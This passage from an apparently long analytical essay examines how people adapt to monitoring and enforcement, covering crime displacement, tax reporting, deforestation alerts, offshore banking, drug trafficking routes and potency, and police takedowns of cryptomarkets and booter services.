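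Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, came closest to solving the problem of police records by using street observers instead. They studied a crackdown in Jersey City, New Jersey, at one site known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution. Over nine months, observers counted what happened on the streets at both sites and in the surrounding blocks. Observed drug activity fell by 58% and prostitution by 45%, and both also fell in the surrounding blocks. Fieldwork and interviews with people the police had arrested supported the conclusion that offenders hadn't moved to those blocks.

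This is strong evidence against displacement by place, because the observers would have seen a dealer on the next corner whether or not the police caught him. It is weaker evidence against concealment, because the observers watched streets and could not count sales inside flats or meetings arranged by phone. The study also covered only two sites, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They had planned a third, for burglary, but dropped it because the police did too little there.

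### Evasion where the monitor does not look

Street crime studies rarely measure the hidden part of an activity. Tax records sometimes make this possible, because a firm must report both its income and its spending, and a tax authority may be able to check one much better than the other.

In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose reported revenue didn't match information from other sources. Most of the firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and matched the authority's estimate if they had been told it. Judged by reported revenue alone, the letters worked very well on the firms that answered.

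The Ecuadorian firms mentioned earlier reported more revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue, according to Carrillo and colleagues. On average, a firm that reported another $100,000 in sales would also claim another $96,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, it would owe an extra $1,000, instead of the $25,000 it would owe if its reported costs had stayed the same.

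Some of these costs may have been real, since a firm that hid its sales might also have left out the purchases behind them. But this probably doesn't explain the whole adjustment, because the costs matched the new revenue so closely and leaving them out earlier would have meant giving up a deduction. More plausibly, firms corrected the figure that the authority could check and changed another that it couldn't. Revenue alone would have made the enforcement look successful, but the researchers could also see the costs, which appeared on the same tax return.

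In a summary of their study, Carrillo and colleagues argue that outside information could become more useful as it covers more transactions and as the authority becomes better able to check the remaining figures.

Monitoring in the Brazilian Amazon had a similar problem, because small clearings were hard to detect. In 2004, Brazil began using a satellite system called DETER to alert inspectors to recent forest clearing. The satellites could reliably detect only clearings larger than about 25 hectares, so a landowner who cleared smaller patches was less likely to trigger an alert. A separate annual survey, PRODES, mapped clearings as small as 6.25 hectares. It came too late to stop the clearing, but researchers could use it to see much of what the alerts missed.

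That survey recorded a fall in deforestation from nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 5,000 in 2012, but farm prices, credit rules and many other things also changed in those years. To isolate the effect of enforcement, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, relied on the fact that clouds block the satellites' view. Municipalities with more cloud cover received fewer fines, and then lost more forest the following year. Since the researchers measured forest loss with the more detailed annual survey, a simple switch to clearings between 6.25 and 25 hectares can't explain the result.

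Small clearings nonetheless made up a growing share of the total, and researchers disagree about how much of this was deliberate. In *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, Richards and colleagues (2017) compared the official figures with other measures of forest loss and found that they diverged after 2008, by which time Brazil had begun using the official maps for enforcement. They argue that landowners learned to clear forest in ways and places that the official system didn't count. But the other measures also include some fire damage and loss of regrown forest, which the official survey was never meant to record.

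The share of small clearings can rise without any evasion. A hypothetical region loses 10,000 hectares a year to large clearings and 5,000 to small ones. If enforcement stops 80% of the large clearings and none of the small ones, the small clearings' share rises from a third to 71%, even though no landowner has switched to smaller clearings. To show that landowners were splitting their clearings, researchers would need to find that the total area of small clearings had grown, preferably on properties whose owners used to make large ones. Otherwise, small farmers who were never likely to clear 25 hectares at once would be mistaken for evaders.

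Splitting is easier to identify in banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and some customers divide their deposits to stay below this threshold. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. It leaves far more evidence than a small forest clearing because the bank still records every deposit. Banks must also add up each customer's cash transactions during the day and report suspicious patterns below the threshold.

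A monitor can detect activity below a reporting threshold if someone keeps records of smaller amounts and adds them together. Splitting a deposit to stay under the threshold, known as structuring, may then draw attention to the person who does it. But the monitor may also punish people who had nothing else to hide. In 2017, an inspector general at the US Treasury reviewed cases in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected structuring, and found that most of the money came from lawful sources. Some people make small deposits because they dislike paperwork or misunderstand the rule, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof of another crime.

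### Closing one haven or nearly all of them

Offshore banking shows what happens when monitoring covers only some of an evader's options. For decades, people could hide money from their home tax authority by depositing it in a country with strict bank secrecy. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies pressed these tax havens to sign treaties on sharing bank information. Each treaty covered one pair of countries and usually required the tax authority to ask about a particular person, so the authority had to suspect someone before it could learn anything.

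Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential data on bank deposits to study the effect of these treaties. When a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11%. The money mostly moved to havens without a treaty with the depositor's home country instead of returning home, and the havens that cooperated least gained deposits. This shift was visible because the data covered many havens. In a single haven's statistics, the fall in deposits would have looked like modest progress.

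This was displacement by place, but unlike the dealer who moves two streets away, the depositors had moved to places that their tax authority couldn't see. Money is much easier to move than a drug market or a farm. If a depositor has ten equally suitable havens, treaties with nine of them may achieve very little when a transfer to the tenth is cheap, while the tenth treaty would remove the last place to hide. The benefit of wider coverage can therefore come late and suddenly, though in practice it comes more gradually, because havens differ in safety and convenience and many depositors didn't move their money even when a treaty took effect.

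Governments later adopted a much broader system, the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify accounts belonging to foreign residents and report them to their own government, which sends the information to the account holder's home country every year. A tax authority no longer has to suspect someone before it receives information about their account. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than a hundred jurisdictions have since joined.

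Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, estimate that the new rules reduced deposits in tax havens by more than a tenth. The fall after the earlier treaties was similar in size but largely reflected money moving between havens, which was much harder once nearly all of them shared information. Casi and colleagues still found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which collects information on Americans' foreign accounts through its own system but has not joined the common standard.

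Deposits are also an incomplete measure of success, because someone who starts declaring an offshore account may leave the money where it is. Evasion can therefore fall without any change in deposits. In its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, the EU Tax Observatory (2023) estimates that households still hold offshore wealth worth about a tenth of the world's annual output, but that the part escaping tax has fallen by about two-thirds in less than a decade. Such estimates are uncertain because people are trying to hide the wealth, but a reduction of this size would be far larger than the earlier treaties achieved.

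The new system had wider coverage and replaced information on request with automatic reports, and these two improvements together best explain the change in results. Even with a worldwide network of the old treaties, tax authorities would still have needed to know whom to ask about. If only a few havens had sent automatic reports, depositors could have moved their money to the others.

The remaining gaps show that coverage has to include types of assets as well as countries. The common standard requires banks to report financial accounts but generally leaves out property that people own directly. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, found that after automatic exchange began, investors from the countries it exposed bought more British property through companies in tax havens.

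## Selection and adaptation in the drug trade

Enforcement changes who is in the drug trade as well as how they work, because a trafficker who fails to hide may spend years in prison. An offshore depositor who loses one haven, by contrast, still has his money and can look for another.

Enforcement can make drug traffickers harder to find through selection or adaptation. Selection occurs when police remove the traffickers who hide badly, leaving those who hide better, even if nobody learns anything. Adaptation occurs when traffickers who stay active learn to change their methods.

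### How arrests favour careful traffickers

Suppose 1,000 traffickers work in a country. Half are careless, half are careful, and none of them change their habits. Each year the police catch 40% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, and nobody replaces those caught.

| Year | Careless | Careful | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| 2 | 300 | 450 | 165 | 22% |
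| 3 | 180 | 405 | 113 | 19% |

By the third year, 69% of the remaining traffickers are careful, and the detection rate has fallen by about a quarter. But the trade has shrunk from 1,000 people to 585 and has fewer careful traffickers than at the start.

Drug markets rarely shrink like this, because newcomers replace the traffickers who go to prison. Suppose instead that newcomers fill every vacant place, and that half of them are careless. The police soon catch most of the careless ones, while the careful ones last for years. The population eventually settles at 200 careless and 800 careful traffickers, the same total as before. The police catch 160 of them a year, so the detection rate is now 16%.

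Adaptation could have produced a similar result much faster. If the 500 careless traffickers had copied the careful ones in the first year, the detection rate would have dropped to 10% at once. Researchers can't tell the two processes apart from arrest figures alone, because the detection rate falls in both. They would have to follow the same traffickers over time to see whether any changed their methods.

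Keeping investigative methods secret slows adaptation, but it doesn't prevent selection, which happens even if traffickers never learn how the police caught the others. Selection also depends on whom the police pursue. If they go after the largest organisations first, the survivors may be small rather than skilful.

### Competitive adaptation in Colombia

Kenney (2006), in *From Pablo to Osama*, studied how Colombian traffickers and the agencies pursuing them learned from competing with each other, a process he calls competitive adaptation. He drew on interviews with former traffickers and other hard-to-reach people. In his account, smuggling enterprises adapt in response to practical experience and technical information, and keep what they learn in their practices and procedures. A useful method can therefore outlast the person who thought of it, which limits how much knowledge the police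 remove with each arrest.

Traffickers and police get different information from the same shipments. A trafficker knows about every load he sends, including those that arrive. If he loses two loads out of ten on one route and none on another, he can compare the routes without knowing how the police found the two. The police know about the loads they find but have to learn about the rest from informants, intercepted messages and people they arrest.

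Small networks can also act on information sooner than enforcement agencies. A crew of five can change its boat or route after one conversation, while an agency may need money, legal authority, new training and the agreement of a foreign government before it can change its patrols. The agency has more people and equipment, but coordinating them takes time.

Interviews like Kenney's can show that traffickers learn and how, but not how much their learning lowered the detection rate. Former traffickers may also remember their clever changes better than their failures. A small crew is also at a disadvantage because it sees only its own losses and may not know that a safer route has opened 500 kilometres away.

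### A model of traffickers and interdiction forces

In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) examined how a whole trafficking network responds to losses. Their model, NarcoLogic, simulates cocaine shipments through Central America and the interdiction forces that try to intercept them. It is agent-based, meaning that separate decision-makers follow simple rules and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions.

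The model has three kinds of decision-maker. Two large organisations represent the Mexican and Colombian groups that direct the trade, and they choose which transport points to use. A local group runs each point, buys cocaine from points further south and decides how to divide it among buyers further north. A single interdiction force represents the American-led operation and its partners in the region.

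Each simulated month, the large organisations choose transport points according to expected profit and past losses. The interdiction force chooses which stretches of route to police, favouring those where it expects the most success. If a shipment crosses a policed stretch, the force seizes all of it, and the groups at both ends raise their estimate of the risk. At the model's baseline setting, which gives every past month equal weight, that estimate is

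*risk* = (*I* + 2) / (*t* + 2.5)

where *I* is the number of months with a seizure on that stretch and *t* is the number of months of experience. A group with no experience puts the risk at 80%. After ten months without a seizure, its estimate falls to 16%, and a seizure in the eleventh month raises it to 22%. Traffickers thus start out wary of a new route and grow confident as loads get through. They also give extra weight to unusually large profits, which can keep them on a risky route.

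At the end of each month, each large organisation compares its losses with the amount it is willing to lose. If losses exceed that limit, it opens new transport points, and the greater the excess, the more it opens, up to a maximum. If losses stay below the limit, it drops its riskiest points and concentrates on fewer routes, which saves money because fewer groups share the profit. The interdiction force also returns to places where it made large seizures until they yield less, and its capacity grows when it exceeds its seizure target.

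To test the model, Magliocca and colleagues compared its output for the years up to 2014 with a US government database of estimated cocaine shipments. They had tuned the model on some of the places they tested it on, but predicted the flows through others independently. The model reproduced the southward spread of trafficking from Guatemala and Honduras, and its volumes were broadly realistic in seven of the eight areas examined.

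In the simulation, traffickers first used long, direct routes to the north, which were the most profitable but also the most exposed. Seizures pushed them towards shorter stages further south, a shift researchers call the balloon effect. Cocaine reached Panama in 2006–2008, at first in large amounts through a few points. As seizures followed, traffickers split it among many changing points (the cockroach effect). By 2012, more cocaine was passing through Panama overall, although less was passing through individual points.

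A version without the large organisations performed much worse. The local groups reacted only to nearby risks and never moved into some of the remote areas where the database recorded heavy traffic. This complicates the idea that small networks adapt best. A small group may change quickly, but in this model, reaching those remote areas also required organisations that could see the whole region.

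With capacity above the baseline, the force seized more cocaine, but the total value of its seizures did not clearly increase. One likely reason is that cocaine gains value on its way north. The model prices it at $4,500 a kilogram in Panama and adds $4.46 for each kilometre, so a tonne is worth $4.5 million there and nearly $9 million 1,000 kilometres further on. Traffickers can therefore tolerate losing more cocaine early in the journey. Extra capacity also made shipments smaller, but it did not reduce the number of active transport points.

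From these results, Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction has made trafficking as widespread and hard to eradicate as it is. The model supports the claim about spread better than the claim about eradication, because it takes the total amount of cocaine entering Central America from the government database instead of letting that amount change in response to enforcement. It can therefore show how interdiction spreads the trade, but not whether more or less cocaine would have entered without interdiction.

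The model is also limited to movement. Its traffickers can avoid a policed route but can't hide a load on one, since the force seizes everything that crosses. Similarly, the database covers only known shipments, so undetected flows could not appear in the test.

Enforcement can still become harder when traffickers spread out. The area that American forces and their partners try to cover grew from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017, according to Magliocca and colleagues. If the number of patrols stays the same, each has to cover a larger area, and the detection rate may fall even if traffickers get no better at hiding. The United States aimed to seize 40% of the cocaine by 2015, but the share seized had never exceeded 25%.

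Better interdiction may still be possible. *NarcoLogic* (Magliocca, 2019) describes a plan to combine the model with a method for choosing where to deploy forces. The aim is to find strategies that weaken and contain traffickers instead of scattering them.

### What close elections in Mexico revealed

A simulation can reproduce a historical pattern for the wrong reasons. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) provides stronger evidence that crackdowns move drug traffic. Governments don't choose at random where to crack down, so simply comparing places with and without a crackdown could mislead. Dell therefore compared municipalities where the National Action Party, or PAN, narrowly won the mayoral election with those where it narrowly lost. PAN led Mexico's campaign against traffickers, and its mayors contributed to that campaign. Close results depend largely on chance,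 so the two groups of municipalities should otherwise be similar.

Dell mapped the roads from drug-producing areas to the U.S. border and major ports. In the simplest version of her model, each trafficker takes the shortest route that avoids municipalities with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. The model predicted which other municipalities would gain drug traffic as these mayors took office. Dell had not used changes in drug seizures to make these predictions, so she could test the predictions against those changes.

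When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that police seized marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18%. The result held when Dell excluded municipalities next to a crackdown, so it doesn't simply reflect police becoming more active across a region. Cocaine seizures didn't rise along the same routes, as they should have if police had merely searched harder. Cocaine generally enters Mexico at other places and follows other roads. When Dell added elections up to 2010, the results were broadly similar, but the increase in value was no longer statistically significant.

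This is good evidence that some traffic moved, but it doesn't show how much. The 18% is the increase in seizures on an alternative route, not the share of Mexico's drugs that changed route. Dell explains that she lacked the data on production and seizure rates needed to estimate that share. The test also provides little evidence about concealment, because it depends on the police still finding drugs on the new routes at roughly the old rate.

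The crackdowns did great harm even where traffickers didn't get better at hiding. Municipalities where PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than those where it narrowly lost. Over 85% of the drug-related violence was traffickers killing each other, and Dell's evidence suggests that rivals were trying to seize territory from groups that the crackdown had weakened. As in the replacement example, removing or weakening one trafficker opened a place for another, but here the newcomers fought over it. Violence also rose along the alternative routes, though by much less.

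Dell's results differ from those of Magliocca and colleagues on who makes the decisions. Her model predicted seizures better when many small traffickers chose their own routes than when one person chose for each large organisation, which fits other evidence that local cells make most decisions. The setting may explain the difference, since a Mexican group can plan a whole journey to the border by itself, whereas cocaine crossing Central America changes hands several times.

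### The iron law of prohibition

Traffickers can also make a drug easier to hide by making it more potent. A drug that is twice as strong takes up half the space for the same number of doses, so it also costs less to carry. In 1986, the economist Richard Cowan stated this as a general rule, which he called the iron law of prohibition: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." Unlike the route studies, this claim is directly about concealment.

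Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) traces how the idea entered medical journals. In 2017, the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis applied it to the American opioid crisis. They pointed to the national ban on alcohol in the 1920s, when drinkers moved from beer and wine to spirits. They argued that as the authorities restricted prescription painkillers, users similarly turned to heroin, and suppliers then replaced heroin with fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid.

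Fentanyl is a compact drug. An article in Scientific American estimates that it is perhaps 30 to 50 times as strong by weight as the street heroin it is replacing, and that Americans consumed less than 10 tonnes of pure fentanyl in 2021. The United States imports more than a million tonnes of avocados alone from Mexico every year, so inspectors have to look for a tiny amount of fentanyl in an enormous volume of lawful trade.

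But drugs also become stronger without a crackdown. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023) note that THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, made up no more than 5% of the illegal cannabis that American police seized before 2000. Within a few years of legalisation, licensed shops were selling cannabis flower that averaged over 20% and extracts that averaged nearly 70%. Prohibition may still affect potency, but a rise can have other causes, so the arrival of a stronger drug is weak evidence for the iron law unless researchers can rule those causes out.

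Compactness can't be the whole reason traffickers switched from heroin to fentanyl. In an interview with Undark, Jonathan Caulkins pointed out that much fentanyl arrives in pills that weigh 120 milligrams and contain only about 2 milligrams of the drug. The traffickers are therefore smuggling about 60 times the necessary weight, when they could press the pills after crossing the border. By Scientific American's ratio, 2 milligrams of fentanyl replaces only 60 to 100 milligrams of street heroin, so a smuggler who carries finished pills may save no weight by switching. Compactness could still matter for powder that dealers send by post.

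In *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (2019), a study for the research organisation RAND, Pardo, Taylor and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on changes in production and trade. Simpler methods for making fentanyl spread online, buyers could order the drug from abroad, and China's chemical industry grew beyond what its regulators could oversee. Suppliers adopted fentanyl largely to cut costs or get around drug laws, while many heroin users preferred to avoid it.

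The timing supports this account. The United States had banned heroin for generations before fentanyl took hold around 2013, so the ban alone can't explain why the change came then. Illicit fentanyl had appeared several times since the late 1970s, but few chemists could make it, and police ended those outbreaks by shutting down production. Regional differences also support this account. As late as 2017, fentanyl had largely replaced heroin in many New Hampshire markets but remained uncommon in much of the American West, although the same federal ban applied in both places.

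Some people instead blame fentanyl's arrival on a shortage of heroin, which would make enforcement a more plausible cause. Pardo and colleagues doubt that a shortage was enough, because fentanyl appeared at about the same time in Canada and parts of Europe where heroin had not become scarce.

The two explanations overlap. Prohibition favors drugs that are easy to hide, and cheaper chemistry made such a drug widely available. Pardo and colleagues themselves list the difficulty of detecting fentanyl among the reasons for its spread. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the iron law, in which enforcement gives suppliers one reason among several to prefer compact drugs. Beletsky has called it "not an ironclad law."

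Once fentanyl had replaced heroin in a market, it tended to stay. Pardo and colleagues know of no case in which a weaker opioid later replaced it. Fentanyl also killed more people without clearly attracting more users. If enforcement contributed to the switch, this is a serious example of the strong claim, because each act of drug use became more dangerous.

### Prices, shortages and the fall in deaths

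Constantly changing routes and hiding goods raises traffickers' costs, which customers pay through higher prices. Supporters of drug enforcement argue that these prices limit drug use even when most shipments get through. Magliocca and colleagues cite research linking enforcement in producing and transit countries to higher prices than a legal market would have.

Prohibition may keep drugs expensive, but adding more enforcement to an existing ban appears to have a much smaller effect. Dell cites Kuziemko and Levitt's finding that a fifteenfold increase in American imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%. A 10% price rise reduces demand for cocaine by about 5%, so Dell calculates that consumption probably fell by no more than 2.5% to 7.5%.

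Small disruptions can also do harm. Undark describes a study of Marion County, Indiana, which found that fatal overdoses rose for up to three weeks after police seized opioids nearby. The researchers suspect that customers who lost a regular dealer bought unfamiliar drugs and misjudged the dose. The study found an association and doesn't show whether seizures saved lives elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that every seizure saves lives.

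A large and lasting shortage may have a very different effect. PsyPost, a science news site, reports that opioid overdose deaths in Australia fell by 60% after heroin became scarce there in the early 2000s. Something similar may have happened in the United States. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), by a team led by Kasey Vangelov, reports that annual deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by over a third by the end of 2024. The paper draws on American and Canadian government data and discussions among users on Reddit, and argues that a major supply disruption could explain much of the fall.

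Fentanyl became both scarcer and weaker. The likely cause was tighter Chinese control of the chemicals used to make it, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026). Under a strict iron law, greater pressure on supply should have made the drug stronger. The compactness argument doesn't apply to a shortage of ingredients, because a producer who can't get enough of them may sell less fentanyl or dilute it, however easy the finished drug is to hide.

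This explanation remains uncertain. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists other proposed explanations, including the work of the harm reduction movement and the possibility that many of those at highest risk had already died. The second would be a kind of selection among users, because deaths would fall as fewer vulnerable people remained, even if the drugs were as dangerous as before. But it would not by itself explain why fentanyl became weaker.

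If the supply explanation is right, the most effective enforcement targeted lawful chemical suppliers, who are easier to identify than smugglers and have businesses to lose. Its effect could still fade if producers find other suppliers or learn to make fentanyl from chemicals the controls don't cover.

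## Dispersal of online crime after police takedowns

Illegal online trade is often vulnerable because it depends on large websites, much as fentanyl production depends on lawful chemical suppliers. Buyers and sellers who have never met need somewhere to find each other, and a large website suits them best because it offers the widest choice and the most customer reviews. Police who seize that website can stop thousands of sales at once and may learn who made them.

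After a takedown, the trade may disperse from a few visible hubs to many smaller or more private ones, so that each arrest or seizure reveals less. Suppose 12,000 people buy from three websites of equal size, and the police can seize one website a year. The seizure exposes 4,000 customers, a third of the total. If the same customers spread evenly over 60 websites, a seizure exposes only 200 of them, or less than 2%. The detection rate falls sharply even though customers buy as much as before and are no more careful.

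Scattered customers still want choice and reviews, so they have a reason to gather again on whichever site does best. A takedown can therefore break up a market or simply replace its leading site, and researchers have found both outcomes.

### Operation Onymous

Cryptomarkets are websites that sell mainly illegal drugs and use software to hide the location of the site and its visitors. Customers pay in bitcoin and review the dealers. Police closed the first, Silk Road, in October 2013, and many of its users moved to rival sites. In November 2014, agencies from the United States and 16 European countries closed several more in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra, and arrested 17 people.

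*Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) measured its effects using web pages that an independent researcher had saved between January 2014 and March 2015. The pages came from those three markets and from Agora and Evolution, two large markets that the police didn't target, and covered 7,280 dealers and about 226,000 listings. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated sales from the number of customer reviews. They relied on broad trends instead of formal statistical tests because the saved pages were incomplete and irregular.

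They also looked for dealers from before the operation on the two surviving markets.

| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

The first row shows that more than nine in ten dealers who depended on the closed markets disappeared, but this may overstate the effect of the takedowns. The researchers could follow a dealer only if he kept the same name or a very similar one, so they could not distinguish dealers who quit from those who opened an account under a new name, moved to a smaller cryptomarket, or went back to selling in person. Some would also have left without any police action, because dealer accounts tend to be short-lived.

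Fewer new dealers also joined the surviving markets, where sales fell until the end of December. Sales recovered in the first week of 2015 and eventually went far above their earlier level, with Evolution accounting for about 72% of them. By March, the number of active dealers had almost returned to its October peak. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that the deterrent effect lasted one or two months. Prices didn't rise, which is surprising if the remaining dealers thought their work had become riskier.

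Onymous left more of the trade on a single website instead of dispersing it. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni argue that buyers nevertheless became more cautious and turned to fewer, more trusted dealers, much as crackdowns on street markets have often led dealers to sell only to people they know. Their evidence is that the average dealer's share of sales had been falling before the operation and then levelled off at about 0.1%. But this is weak evidence about whom buyers trusted, because an average share depends only on the number of dealers. In a market with 1,000 dealers, the average is 0.1% whether they all sell the same amount or one of them sells nearly everything.

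### Running Hansa before closing it

In 2017, the FBI and the Dutch police tried to exploit users' tendency to move to rival sites after a takedown, in a joint effort called Operation Bayonet. The FBI shut down AlphaBay, then the leading cryptomarket, in early July and kept quiet about its role. Many users fled to a smaller market called Hansa, which the Dutch police were already running in secret. They had traced its server after a tip and taken control after arranging the arrest of its administrators in Germany. They ran the site for 27 days and switched off the encryption of private messages, which let them read details such as customers' street addresses. On about 20 July they closed Hansa and announced what they had done, and the FBI admitted that it had taken down AlphaBay.

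Police who secretly run a market instead of closing it immediately can collect new information from users who believe it is safe, as well as the records already on its servers. The users who quickly join it after another market closes are those most determined to continue, so the police learn about the people whom the first closure failed to deter. When the police announce that they ran the market, everyone else has a reason to suspect the next one.

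Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for these effects on Dream Market, which became the largest cryptomarket after the operation. Daily registrations on its forum rose from about 20 to more than 60. They examined all 220 vendors who joined in July and August 2017, searching for each vendor's history by username and by PGP key, a code that lets customers check that a message comes from the same vendor as before.

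Of the 220 vendors, 131 were linked to earlier accounts on AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Two-thirds of these 131 had kept both their username and their key. Another 20% had changed only the key, 8% only the username and 6% both. Vendors who change both normally cannot be traced, but a few could be because of mistakes such as registering the new key with an old email address.

The other 89 vendors had no traceable history. Some were probably beginners, and others may have successfully abandoned an old identity. Their number kept growing after the police announced the Hansa operation, while vendors with a traceable Hansa account stopped arriving. Van Wegberg and Verburgh take this as a sign that the takeover frightened vendors into starting again under new identities, which a simple closure had not done.

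This is plausible but far from proven. Hansa was a small market, so few of its vendors would have turned up on Dream Market in any case. The researchers do not say how many vendors without a past joined in an ordinary month, so it is unclear whether 89 was unusual. The FBI also revealed its part in closing AlphaBay that same day, so the change could be a response to either announcement.

If the interpretation is right, the operation gave the police information about thousands of users but also led some vendors to cut the link to their past accounts, which made them harder to follow. Those vendors had to start again without reviews or regular customers.

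### Attack-for-hire websites

Researchers can't count cryptomarket sales that move off the websites. They have better data on booters, which are paid services that flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Researchers can detect many of these attacks without knowing who ordered them. They run decoy computers that resemble the misconfigured machines booters use to multiply their traffic, and record each attack that tries to use one. Many booters also advertise a running total of their attacks. Like the wastewater tests for cocaine, these sources don't depend on arrests.

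*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used both sources to study police action up to April 2019. It modelled the number of attacks per week, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal changes such as school holidays. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to two later waves of seizures and added data from a security company. The first five rows of the table come from *Booting the Booters* and the last two from *Assessing the Aftermath*.

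| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Further sentencing of one creator of Mirai, a powerful attack tool, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
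| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | no clear change | none |

Closing many services at once, or closing the place where customers found them, generally had a longer-lasting effect than closing one service. The Mirai case appears to be an exception, but other events disrupted the market around the same time, and Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from court cases.

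The researchers first looked for unusual dips in the number of attacks and then matched them to events in the news, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, for instance, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably because users were retaliating against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

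Vu and colleagues treat their figure for December 2022 as an upper limit on what the police achieved, because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas anyway. Some of the researchers had also helped the police choose and monitor the targets, but the team still judged the results to be short-lived.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 operation using separate data from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks pass traffic to each other. It too found only a temporary fall in attack traffic, and one booter was soon operating again from a new address. The evidence that booter takedowns reduce attacks only briefly is therefore fairly strong.

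### Where the booters and their customers went

The clearest case of dispersal followed HackForums' ban on booters in 2016. The forum had been a central place for booters to advertise and for customers to compare them. After the ban, according to Vu and colleagues, booters promoted themselves through separate channels on Discord and Telegram, and no central site took the forum's place. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in 2018. Investigators who could once have watched much of the trade in one place now had to find and follow many channels. But customers had to find the channels too, so attacks stayed below their expected level for 13 weeks.

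The December 2018 operation instead concentrated the market. It closed two of the three largest booters, and the third eventually held about 60% of the recovering market. Collier and colleagues point out that this made the market more vulnerable, because the police could do much more damage by closing that one service.

After the seizures of December 2022, the market recovered mainly through new, small booters. Two large services, which together claimed over half of all reported attacks, survived both waves but didn't absorb the customers of those that closed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the same research, contrasts this with earlier takedowns, after which major booters suddenly gained market share. The market therefore dispersed only partly, with scattered newcomers operating alongside the two large services.

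Vu and colleagues also tracked the seized services. The first wave hit 48 booters, about half of those operating, and 23 of them never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The second wave hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The nine repeat targets typically needed only an hour to get a newly registered address working, which suggests their operators had prepared. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily take them, fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

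Every booter returned after the second wave of takedowns, which may reflect selection as well as adaptation. The first wave drove out the less committed operators, so the second mostly hit people who had already shown they would reopen.

The revived sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had, presumably because many customers didn't know the new address or didn't trust it. But the number of attacks returned to its previous level after about six weeks. Most of the remaining activity had moved to services or methods that the visit figures didn't cover, so a police force that tracked only the sites it knew would have concluded that the takedowns were a large and lasting success.

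Even the decoy computers can miss some of this movement. From March 2019, the number of attacks booters reported kept growing, while the number the decoys recorded levelled off. Collier and colleagues believe booters were switching to a method that doesn't use the kind of machine the decoys imitate.

Most customers did little to hide. Visitors to a seized address reached a police warning page that recorded the visit. Only about 2% of visits came through a publicly known service for disguising the visitor's location, and none came through Tor, the anonymity network on which cryptomarkets depend. Some visitors may have used disguises that the researchers couldn't recognise. Still, few customers seem to have learned to conceal themselves, and the market became harder to follow mainly because customers moved between services.

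### Encrypted phones and the FBI's own network

Booter customers need little secrecy because the police rarely prosecute them. Some large-scale drug traffickers, who need more, have paid specialist companies for phones that send encrypted messages. These phones are harder for the police to deal with because the companies sell them for concealment. But they have the same weakness as a large drug website, since thousands of people who want to hide from the police rely on one company.

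In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into the network of EncroChat, an encrypted phone company, and read users' messages for weeks before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. Belgian, French and Dutch police then gained access to messages on Sky ECC, a larger competitor, whose service ended in March 2021. Each time, customers who wanted to keep using encrypted phones had to find another provider.

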